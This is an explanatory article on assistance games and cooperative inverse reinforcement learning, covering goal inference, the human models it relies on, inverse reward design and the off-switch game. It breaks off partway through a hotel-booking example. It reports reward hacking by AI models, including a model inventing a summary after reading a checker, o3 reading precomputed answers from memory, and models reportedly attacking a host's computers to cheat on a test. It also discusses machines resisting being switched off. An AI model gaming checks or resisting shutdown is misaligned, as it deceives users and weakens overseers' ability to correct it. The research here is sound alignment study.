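# Assistance games and the human model they depend on

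## Doing what people mean, and learning goals from behavior

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system working on the same task. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on, and the AI has to learn this from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) first formalized the idea, which researchers initially called by the paper's title or its abbreviation, CIRL. Assistance games are part of AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people want from them.

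Ordinarily, an AI designer writes down an objective, such as a score, and the machine searches for the behavior that scores highest. The result is only as good as the match between the score and what the designer had in mind. Assistance games are a response to this problem.

### Why written objectives go wrong

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), when learning machines could do little more than play checkers. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory makes six months' worth of unsalable bottles before its owner learns that production should have stopped, and the owner goes bankrupt. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for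 his son's death. Wiener warned that when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in, they need to be certain that the purpose they gave it is the one they truly want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The standard small example comes from *Intelligent Agents* (2010), a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. It considers a vacuum-cleaning robot scored on how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The robot can maximize that score by repeatedly cleaning up the dirt and dumping it back on the floor. Russell and Norvig suggest scoring the floor instead, with a point for each clean square at each time step and perhaps a penalty for electricity use and noise. This objective is better, but it still doesn't capture everything the owner may care about. A robot that does a mediocre job all the time can earn the same average score as one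 that cleans energetically and takes long breaks, even if the owner would prefer one of them.

Designers can fix a bad objective once they have seen it fail, but the fix covers only the failure they noticed. In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded it for speed and punished it for collisions of the front bumper, and it started driving backward.

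Researchers call this behavior specification gaming or reward hacking, and it has grown along with the systems. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, traces it to the use of proxy measures, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and passing tests for working code. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a language model could score well by doing something its users did not intend. Every leading model they tested did so at least some of the time in most of the settings. In one setting, the model had to summarize a set of articles, but one file was empty, and a program checked only that each answer was present and in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then invented a summary of the missing article. The team also compared four pairs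 of models before and after reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well, and found that the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%.

Most of those models date from 2025. Rogero lists later, more serious cases. In one from July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test.

### "Do what I mean"

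An obvious remedy is to have the machine follow the intention behind an instruction instead of its letter. The phrase "Do What I Mean" is older than the research field. Mitchell learned to program on a Symbolics Lisp Machine, whose operating system had a command with that name, spelled DWIM. A user who got an error could type it, and the machine would try to work out what the user had meant to do. It succeeded surprisingly often.

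*Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, describes levels of doing what people mean for more powerful systems, using the example of a request to cure a patient's cancer. An AI at the lowest level has no grasp of human intentions, so the user may have to veto plans that remove the cancer but kill the patient. At a higher level, the AI has a psychological model of its users and can guess that they ask because they want the patient to be healthier. At the top level, it does what it thinks they would have asked for if they were as smart as the AI.

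These levels differ in how they define what a person "means". It could be what the person has in mind now or what they would want after learning more, and these can differ. An instruction to follow intent must therefore specify what counts as intent, and its writer can get that wrong, just as the vacuum robot's designer did. Adding an instruction to read the specification as its writer intended doesn't solve the problem, because that instruction must also specify what counts as intent.

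A version of this instruction is in daily use in Anthropic's Claude models. The company trains them on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of how they should behave, which asks them to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed. *Claude's Constitution* also separates what people ask for from their final goals, and both of these from background preferences they might never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. A few examples can help a great deal because the model has already learned so much about people from human writing. They do not define intent, however, and much is left to the model's judgment.

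The essay *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* proposes "do what I mean and check" as the central goal for advanced AI, because nobody would then have to specify human values precisely. Checking catches misreadings as long as people keep doing it, but they may have stopped by the stage Arbital describes, when the AI almost always gets the meaning right and occasionally gets it very wrong.

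A second difficulty is that a system can know what someone wants and have no motive to provide it. Better interpretation does not solve this. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found evidence of the problem in OpenAI's model o3. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its actions were what the user intended. METR also added a sentence to the prompt of one task asking o3 to use only methods that the designer likely intended. The model cheated in 80% of runs without the sentence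 and 95% with it. With only 20 runs for each prompt, the rise may be chance, but the request did not help.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success with prompts that told a model not to exploit a specific feature of its environment. These prompts substantially reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it. The models and tasks were different, so the results are only roughly comparable. Such prompts also work only against exploits that somebody has foreseen, and patching the objective has the same limitation.

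Mitchell argued in 2022 that the first step toward teaching machines ethical concepts was to get them to grasp humanlike concepts at all. The o3 results suggest that a machine can understand fairly well what its users intend and still act against it. In an assistance game, the AI is motivated to serve the person by definition, because its reward is the person's reward. Whether training can produce a system with that motive is a separate question. The AI doesn't know the objective, however, and has to learn it from the person's behavior.

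### Inferring a goal from a morning routine

Suppose a household robot watches a person get up, wash and walk into the kitchen, and must prepare the right drink. A *reward function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. Here the only unknown is whether the person wants coffee or tea, and the *reward parameter*, θ, stands for whichever is true. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each situation, and it may involve chance. A person who wants coffee might have the policy of walking to the coffee machine on most mornings and absent-mindedly filling the kettle on the rest.

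The household mostly drinks tea, so before the person does anything the robot gives coffee a probability of 20% and tea 80%. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. Then the person walks to the coffee machine. How far this should move the robot depends on how probable the action is under each hypothesis, which is its *likelihood*. Say that someone who wants coffee goes to the machine 90% of the time, and someone who wants tea does so 10% of the time, perhaps because the mugs stand next to it. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

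P(coffee | goes to machine) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The answer, 69%, is the probability of coffee after the observation, called the *posterior*. If the person now reaches for the coffee beans, the robot repeats the calculation with 69% as its new prior.

A robot that learns that a person wants coffee should make it for them and have it ready before they finish washing their face. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that adopted the person's reward function as its own would want to have coffee itself. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell described such a robot washing its own face and then trying to drink coffee.

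### Inverse reinforcement learning and its models of people

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the general form of this inference. It infers a reward function from observed behavior, the reverse of planning, which starts with a reward function and finds the behavior that earns the most reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

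A person's behavior is usually consistent with more than one reward function. For example, a reward function that gives zero to everything makes every action equally good, so it fits whatever the person does. Ng and Russell characterized the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) handles the ambiguity as the coffee example does, by combining prior knowledge with evidence from a person's actions to assign a probability to each possible reward function.

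Any such method needs likelihoods. In the kitchen example they were given as 90% and 10%, but a real system has to get them from a *human model*, an assumption about how probable each human action is for each possible objective, written P(action | θ). Two human models are common.

The simpler model assumes people are optimal, meaning they always take the best available action for their objective. This makes inference decisive but brittle. If an optimal tea drinker would never approach the coffee machine, one step toward it proves that the person wants coffee. If the person then turns around and fills the kettle, which an optimal coffee drinker would never do, both hypotheses have probability zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer.

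The more forgiving model makes people *Boltzmann-rational*, or "noisily expert" as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it. People choose better actions more often, and worse ones sometimes:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action and then continuing well, if θ is the objective. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each exponential by the sum over all available actions gives the probabilities. The number β ≥ 0 sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the person approaches the optimal human of the first model. The formula also makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward rarer than mistakes that lose little, which is a large part of its appeal.

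In the kitchen there are two actions, going to the coffee machine and filling the kettle. Let the action that suits the person's wish be worth 1 and the other worth 0. Someone who wants coffee then goes to the machine with probability e^β / (e^β + 1), and someone who wants tea does so with probability 1 / (e^β + 1). With the same 20% prior for coffee, one walk to the machine gives these results:

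| Assumed β | P(machine \| wants coffee) | P(machine \| wants tea) | Posterior for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 40% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 93% |

Both rows have the same person, prior and walk across the kitchen. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, a robot built with β = 1 should make tea and a robot built with β = 4 should make coffee. The first robot treats the walk as quite possibly a slip, while the second treats it as close to proof that the person wants coffee. This single observation cannot show which value of β fits the person better.

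Mitchell and the writer Brian Christian disagree about how far such methods extend beyond drinks. Mitchell reports that researchers have taught robots to do backflips by showing people short clips of the robots' attempts and asking which looked best. Christian thinks it would be no great stretch to teach "helpfulness" or "kindness" the same way. Mitchell thinks this underestimates the task, because such notions depend so heavily on context. For instance, people want an assistant to be truthful, but also to withhold some truths to protect someone's privacy or safety.

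In the kitchen example, the designer never wrote down which drink to make, but did write down the two candidate objectives, a prior over them, the value of each action and a value for β. Can a designer let the machine learn the objective, and what must the designer still write down for it to learn correctly?

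## How an assistance game is defined and solved

A designer who wants a machine to learn the objective still has to describe the game in which it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define this game with eight elements, shown here for the household robot.

| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Which drinks are ready, whether the kettle is full |
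| A_H | The human's possible actions | Go to the coffee machine, fill the kettle, wait |
| A_R | The robot's possible actions | Grind beans, boil water, wait |
| T(s′ \| s, a_H, a_R) | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Boiling water usually works, but not if the kettle is empty |
| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | Wants coffee, wants tea |
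| r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward both players receive | 1 if the right drink is ready, otherwise 0 |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | The prior over starting states and objectives | 20% coffee, 80% tea, in an empty kitchen |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much less a later drink is worth |

The game begins with a draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. The human sees θ, which stays fixed for the whole game. The robot doesn't see θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both players look at the current state and choose their actions. They then receive the same reward and see each other's actions, and T determines the next state.

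Each player's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far, and the human's policy can also depend on θ. The robot's policy cannot depend on past rewards, because they could reveal θ. The players aim to maximize the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ.

Economists study a similar situation, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer sets incentives for an employee who has desires of their own. In an assistance game, the robot has no separate desires, and the players differ only in what they know and can do.

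### Learning from someone who knows the robot is there

With a shared reward, the robot no longer learns to want coffee for itself. Its reward depends on whether the person gets coffee, so learning θ only makes it better at helping.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found another fault in IRL that is harder to fix. IRL assumes that people do their task as efficiently as they can, as if the robot were not there. However, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and warn it about leaving the pot on the hot plate too long. Standard IRL does not allow for this kind of teaching, or for the robot to ask what the button with the steam symbol does or make a few bad cups under supervision.

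In an assistance game, the human and the robot both get more reward if the robot understands θ. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither behavior needs a special rule.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how this works in a game with two moves. A person and a robot make office supplies. The person moves first and makes two items: two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees this and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is

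θp + (1 − θ)q

so θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. Every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start.

It is easier to work out the robot's move first. The robot will get no more information, and the reward is linear in θ, so it can act as if θ were equal to m, its average under the robot's current belief. 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and 50 of each are worth 50. The robot should make 90 staples if m is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

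Suppose the person behaves as an "expert" in the IRL sense and makes the two most valuable items. They make two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. They make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

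Now let θ be 0.49, so that the person likes staples very slightly better. They can follow the expert policy or make one of each:

| The person makes | Value | The robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making one of each lowers the value of the person's own move by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.10. By making two staples, the expert correctly shows the robot which item is better but misleads it about how much better.

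The same comparison gives the best choice for every θ. Counting the robot's response, the person is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each item and 92 paperclips. These are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. The mixture is at least as good as the staples when

51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which means θ ≥ 41/92 ≈ 0.446

and at least as good as the paperclips when

51 ≥ 92θ, which means θ ≤ 51/92 ≈ 0.554

So the person should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while the expert does so at only one value of θ.

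The robot has no reason to change its responses when the person starts teaching in this way. If the person makes two staples, θ is now below 41/92 and averages about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still the robot's best response. The person now makes one of each for any θ in the band, but the average there is still 0.5, so the robot's response to that choice also stays the same. Each player's policy is therefore the best response to the other's, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

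The expert's policy is not part of any such pair here, because if the robot responds as well as it can to an expert, the person does better by no longer acting like one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate IRL's assumption about them.

In this game, teaching raises the pair's average payoff over all values of θ only slightly, from 69 to 69.27, because θ falls in the band only about 11% of the time. The gain can be much larger when the robot has more to learn.

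### The 2016 navigation experiment

The original test of this used a robot moving on a grid. In the first half of each game, a simulated person steered the robot. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The reward for each square was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each based on the square's distance from a known point. The robot had to infer the weights, using a standard form of IRL that assumes people are experts who make random errors.

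Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled 500 sets of weights and compared two kinds of demonstration for each, one by an expert and one by a teacher. The expert maximized reward while steering. In their illustration, the expert drove straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that area was. The teacher visited both high-reward areas, and the robot inferred a much more accurate map.

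The teacher chose its path τ by maximizing

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward along the path, where φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the path. The second term penalizes the difference between φ(τ) and φ_θ, the features the robot would expect on average from someone with those weights. The number η sets how much reward the teacher gives up to be clear.

The measure of success was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on the inferred weights instead of the true ones. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the averages:

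| Features | Regret after expert demonstration | Regret after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 |

A follow-up varied β in the Boltzmann formula, which sets how rational the robot assumes its teacher to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration, and if it expects perfect behavior, the teacher cannot show it which of the many sets of weights with the same best path is right.

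The teacher in these tests was a program that had been given the robot's method of inference, and no people took part. The results therefore show how much teaching can help under favorable conditions, but they do not show that people teach this way.

### From two players to one

Checking every policy by hand works for the paperclips and staples game, but larger games need a general method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found one by turning the game into a problem with a single decision-maker.

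The simplest such problem is a *Markov decision process*. One agent sees the state of the world, acts and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the whole state. It gets observations related to the state and uses them to maintain a *belief*, a probability for each state the world might be in. A classic theorem shows that the agent can choose its best action from the belief alone, without remembering the history that led to it.

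Problems with several cooperating agents are usually much harder. If the agents have private observations, each must consider what the others may have seen and what they believe about everyone else. The general problem is NEXP-complete, and known algorithms take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

Assistance games avoid most of this difficulty because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start. Both players see everything that happens afterward, so the human can work out what the robot believes.

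The reduction introduces a coordinator who sees what the robot sees and does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "if you want coffee, go to the machine, and if you want tea, fill the kettle". The human applies the rule to the true θ. The coordinator's instructions can reproduce any pair of policies the two players could follow on their own. The coordinator is a single agent facing a POMDP whose hidden state is the world state together with θ. With |S| world states and |Θ| objectives, the POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states.

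It follows that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot uses only the current state and its belief about θ, and the human uses both of these and θ itself. In the kitchen, a robot that gives coffee a probability of 69% does not need to remember whether that figure came from one walk to the machine or from several smaller clues.

### Why the players must coordinate

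A real kitchen has no such coordinator. An optimal pair of policies is the best the players could do if they agreed on both policies before the human learned θ, but a designer can program only the robot's policy, not the human's.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The obvious convention is that the red button means the red object, but the opposite works equally well as long as both players use it. If the person expects the robot to bring the blue object when they press red, then pressing red is the best way to get it.

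The office-supply game also has a reversed convention, in which two paperclips mean "make 90 staples" and two staples mean "make 90 paperclips". If the robot reads the signals this way, someone who values only staples should make two worthless paperclips, because the robot will then make 90 valuable staples. Since people signal this way, the robot is right to read the signals this way, so this pair of policies is also an equilibrium. It earns about 68.3 on average instead of 69.3, because the person usually wastes their own two items.

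Either convention is sensible if both players use it, so the main danger is a mismatch. If the person uses the reversed convention and the robot uses the ordinary one, a person who values only staples ends up with 92 paperclips and a reward of zero.

Hadfield-Menell proves that some games have several equilibria with different values, so two players can each respond well to the other without having found the best arrangement. People often settle on whichever convention stands out, as with the matching colors, and Fisac and colleagues suggest that robots should use this tendency. They also note that without prior agreement and rational players, the problem of beliefs about beliefs returns. The robot must consider what the person thinks it believes, and the person must consider what the robot thinks about that.

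### Computing a solution

Even with perfect coordination, the POMDP can be too large to solve, because the coordinator has to choose among |A_H|^|Θ| possible rules for the human.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a cooking task. A person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and cannot tell the robot which. At each step, each player prepares bread, meat or tomatoes, or does nothing. A rule for the human assigns one of these four actions to each recipe, so two recipes give 4² = 16 rules. Combining these with the robot's four actions gives the coordinator 64 options at every step. With six recipes, the coordinator has 16,384 options.

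Their solution uses the fact that the human has no uncertainty about θ. A planning algorithm considers possible plans for the robot. Each plan σ consists of an action a_R to take now and a further plan v(a_H) to follow after each possible human action. Once the algorithm has a plan for the robot, it can calculate directly what the human should do for each θ and ignore all the other rules:

V_σ(s, θ) = r(s; θ) + γ max over a_H of Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) V_v(a_H)(s′, θ)

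The sum runs over the possible next states s′. V_σ(s, θ) is the value of the robot's plan if the world is in state s and θ is the true objective. It equals the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, assuming the human chooses the best action. Formulas like this, which calculate values backward from the end of the game, are called Bellman updates. The new update reduces the number of options at each step from |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| to |A_R| and still produces optimal policies.

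With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. The standard method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, while the new one took less than half a second with up to six recipes.

Solving larger games also revealed subtler forms of teaching. In one solution for the sandwich and the soup, the robot starts with the meat, which both recipes need. A person who wants soup starts with the tomatoes. A person who wants a sandwich could usefully prepare bread, but bread also goes into the soup, so they do nothing, and the robot infers from the pause that they want a sandwich. In these tests, the optimal pair always made the right recipe, while a pair that used ordinary IRL failed up to half the time. A small pilot study by Malik and colleagues gave encouraging but very preliminary evidence that real people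 teach robots in this way.

Except in special cases, exact solutions still take too long for a robot to compute while it works. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) identify a class of games in which one well-chosen human action can reveal the goal completely. After that action, the robot faces an ordinary planning problem with a known objective. Their method starts with a person who acts as if alone and a robot that interprets the person's actions on that assumption. They then work out how a person would act to inform that robot, and how a robot should interpret such a person. For this class of games, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of human and robot strategies. They tested the method on a simple block-building task.

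### Learning to play over many rounds

The methods so far calculate both policies before play begins. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who learn their policies by playing repeatedly. In each round, the human sees a preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Both then see the reward. The preference may change from round to round, but the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed in advance.

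They compare the total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Their algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that amount, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. The shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new policy for the assistant. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 1,000 without the code and 100 with it. Computing time grows only polynomially with the number of actions, preferences and rounds.

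The 63% comes from diminishing returns. An assistant's policy is a list with one response for each human action, and the human picks the entry that best suits their current preference. Adding a good response helps less when the list is longer, because the human may already have something nearly as good. Problems with this structure are called submodular, and algorithms can efficiently reach a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimum.

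No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general unless RP = NP. That would mean fast randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP, including many believed to be intractable, and most computer scientists think it is false.

The proof starts from the well-known problem of choosing k sets from an overlapping collection so that together they cover as many elements as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn this into an assistance game in which each element is a preference and each set is an action that satisfies the preferences in it. The human has only k signals, and the assistant can assign one action to each. Finding the best policy therefore means finding the best k sets, and guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e fraction of the maximum coverage was already known to be NP-hard.

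These results concern a different game from the one defined in 2016. In the 2016 game, θ stays fixed, an action can have consequences many steps later, and the robot never sees the reward. Extending the guarantees to long interactions with a fixed preference is an open problem. The assistant in the repeated game needs no model of the human, because it can learn which responses earn high rewards by trying them. In practice, someone would have to supply those rewards after every round. The guarantee also assumes that the human follows the algorithm designed for the human player.

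### Where the human's policy enters

A robot that does not see the reward has to learn θ from the human's actions. Fisac and colleagues give the formula for updating its belief, which in slightly simplified form is

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, θ) × b(θ)

Here b is the robot's belief before the human acts and b′ is its belief afterward. The calculation is the same as in the coffee example, where the likelihoods were 90% and 10%, but the likelihoods now come from the human's policy π_H, which gives the probability of each action for each possible θ. The policy can depend on b because a human teaching the robot takes into account what it already believes.

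π_H is the human model, and it is not one of the eight elements of the game. If the designer solves for an optimal pair of policies, π_H is one half of the solution, and the robot interprets people as if they were following it. If the designer uses IRL, π_H describes someone acting as if alone. The method of Malik and colleagues also works for people who make mistakes, provided the designer can specify how likely each action is given the values of all the actions.

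As Lazarski and Fisac note, the update depends on the human's entire policy, including what the person would have done with a different objective. In the cooking task, a pause is evidence that the person wants a sandwich only because someone who wanted soup would have started with the tomatoes.

In the office-supply game, this choice can determine whether the robot makes paperclips or staples. Suppose the person makes two paperclips. Under the ordinary convention, the robot's average for θ rises from 0.5 to about 0.78, and it makes 90 paperclips. Under the reversed convention, the average falls to about 0.22, and it makes 90 staples. The two robots have the same prior, reward function and observation, and both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

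## The case for assistance games: an uncertain goal and a machine that defers

The main advocates of assistance games, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, accept that a machine needs some model of people. They argue that a machine has a reason to let people correct it when it is unsure of its goal and can learn more about that goal from them, but not when it is certain of a written goal.

### Russell's three principles

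Russell calls the usual way of building AI, with a fixed objective, the "standard model". He argues in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) that the field borrowed this model from a definition of human intelligence. It makes sense to call people intelligent when their actions achieve their own objectives. But the objectives that matter for a machine "are in us, and not in the machines", so a machine that serves them will necessarily be uncertain what they are.

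His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles for designing such machines, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is uncertain at first what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

In an assistance game, the three principles correspond to the shared reward, the prior over θ, and the human actions from which the robot learns. The shared reward fixes the robot's motives before play begins, leaving it to learn what the goal is. The shared reward also determines what is worth learning, so nobody has to program the robot to ignore irrelevant preferences. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a robot that designs computer chips would learn what its user wants from a chip and ignore their other preferences,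 because knowing those would not improve its work.

Russell interprets "behavior" broadly to include choices, commands, requests, permissions and inaction, as well as the things people have made and the institutions they live in. An instruction is therefore evidence about θ, just like a walk to the coffee machine, and the robot can take into account that people misspeak or leave things out. "Stop" is evidence that the current plan is a bad one. A room the robot hasn't touched can also be informative. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) had a robot assume that people had arranged the world to suit themselves before the robot was switched on. According to Russell, such a robot will generally avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know.

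AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that machines must be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, but they continued to assume a known objective. One technical reason this seemed harmless is that a robot unsure of the objective can act on the average of the possibilities if it can get no more evidence. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 100 or −80 to the user. A robot that can learn nothing more should carry it out, because its average value is 10. If the robot can ask first, the average is no longer enough, because the robot will carry out the plan only in the good case, for an expected value of 50.

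Hadfield-Menell described assistance games to Filan as primarily an analytical tool. In 2021, he said that building a current AI system as the solution to an assistance game would not by itself do much to reduce the risk of human extinction, because existing inference methods could not track uncertainty about goals well enough in systems capable of posing that threat.

### A written reward function as evidence

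Reward functions remain popular because they let a designer convey a lot about a goal compactly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) keeps this advantage but has the robot treat the written function as evidence about the true objective.

In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She tests it on dirt and grass and writes a reward function that works well there. The robot then goes somewhere with lava, which Alice never considered. Her function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that optimizes it as written may drive into the lava.

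The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behavior in the setting they have in mind. If r̃ is the written function and θ the true objective, then

P(r̃ | θ) ∝ exp(β × the true reward that a robot following r̃ can expect in the test setting)

This applies the Boltzmann formula again, treating the writing of a reward function as the human action. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer θ from r̃. Alice's tests contained no lava, so a function that heavily penalized lava would have produced the same behavior in them as the one she wrote. The robot therefore learns a lot about dirt and grass but nothing about lava.

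The robot still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut across the lava saves time worth 2, and crossing lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. The shortcut is worth 2 on average, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot judge each path by the worst of a sample of plausible reward functions. The shortcut is then worth −8, so the robot goes around.

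Worst-case planning failed completely when Hadfield-Menell first tried it. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the best behavior, so the inferred reward functions differed by arbitrary amounts, and those amounts determined which one looked worst. The solution was to make all the functions assign the same value to a chosen reference point. If that point is the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there, and if it is typical behavior in the tests, the robot tries to repeat that behavior. Hadfield-Menell concluded that the designer has to specify what the robot does when it doesn't know what to do, because the robot cannot work this out from its own uncertainty.

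In simulations on a grid, robots that used the method reliably avoided lava when their sensors could identify each type of terrain. They did about as well when they had only 50 raw measurements for each square and no category for lava. They did worse when a program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target and the reward function was based on those labels. This made the inference harder, because the robots had to find a function of their raw measurements that matched the behavior Alice wanted and also work out how uncertain to be about it. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, and one registered lava as the target. The robots went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

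A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would prefer it to ask the designer about them. Their model also treats the designer's mistakes as random, although real designers may repeat the same mistake. The model needs at least one candidate reward function close to the true one, and they had not yet tested it with human designers.

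### The off-switch game

People may also need to correct a machine by switching it off. Russell worries that a machine would try to prevent this, because almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would choose not to disable its off switch.

The robot is considering a single action that is worth U to the person. The person acts on the true value of U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. It has three options:

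| The robot's choice | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Act | It bypasses the person and goes ahead | U |
| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| Defer | It proposes the action, and the person allows it or switches the robot off | U if allowed, otherwise 0 |

Assume for now that the person never makes a mistake and allows the action exactly when U is zero or more. Deferring then earns U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(U, 0). The main result takes three steps:

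1. For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0.
2. The same must hold for averages over the robot's belief, so E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0. Deferring is never worse than acting or switching off.
3. If U might be negative, deferring is strictly better than acting, because it avoids the losses. If U might be positive, deferring is strictly better than switching off, because it keeps the gains. If both are possible, deferring is the only best choice.

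The proof holds for any belief about U. A robot that is 99% sure its plan is good still does best to defer, because the person will stop it in the 1% of cases where the plan is bad.

The argument depends on a person controlling the switch. If lightning switched off the robot at random, waiting would let the action go ahead with a fixed probability p, whatever the action's value. Waiting would then be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the value of the better alternative, acting immediately or switching itself off. Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) studied a robot that could not learn about its goal from being switched off. The best they could do was make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

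### Booking a hotel

Russell illustrates the result with an example that Neth (2025) works through in detail in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, a digital assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely.

- Booking without asking is worth the average of −40 and 60, which is 10.
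- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, because there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, and it is then worth 30 on average.

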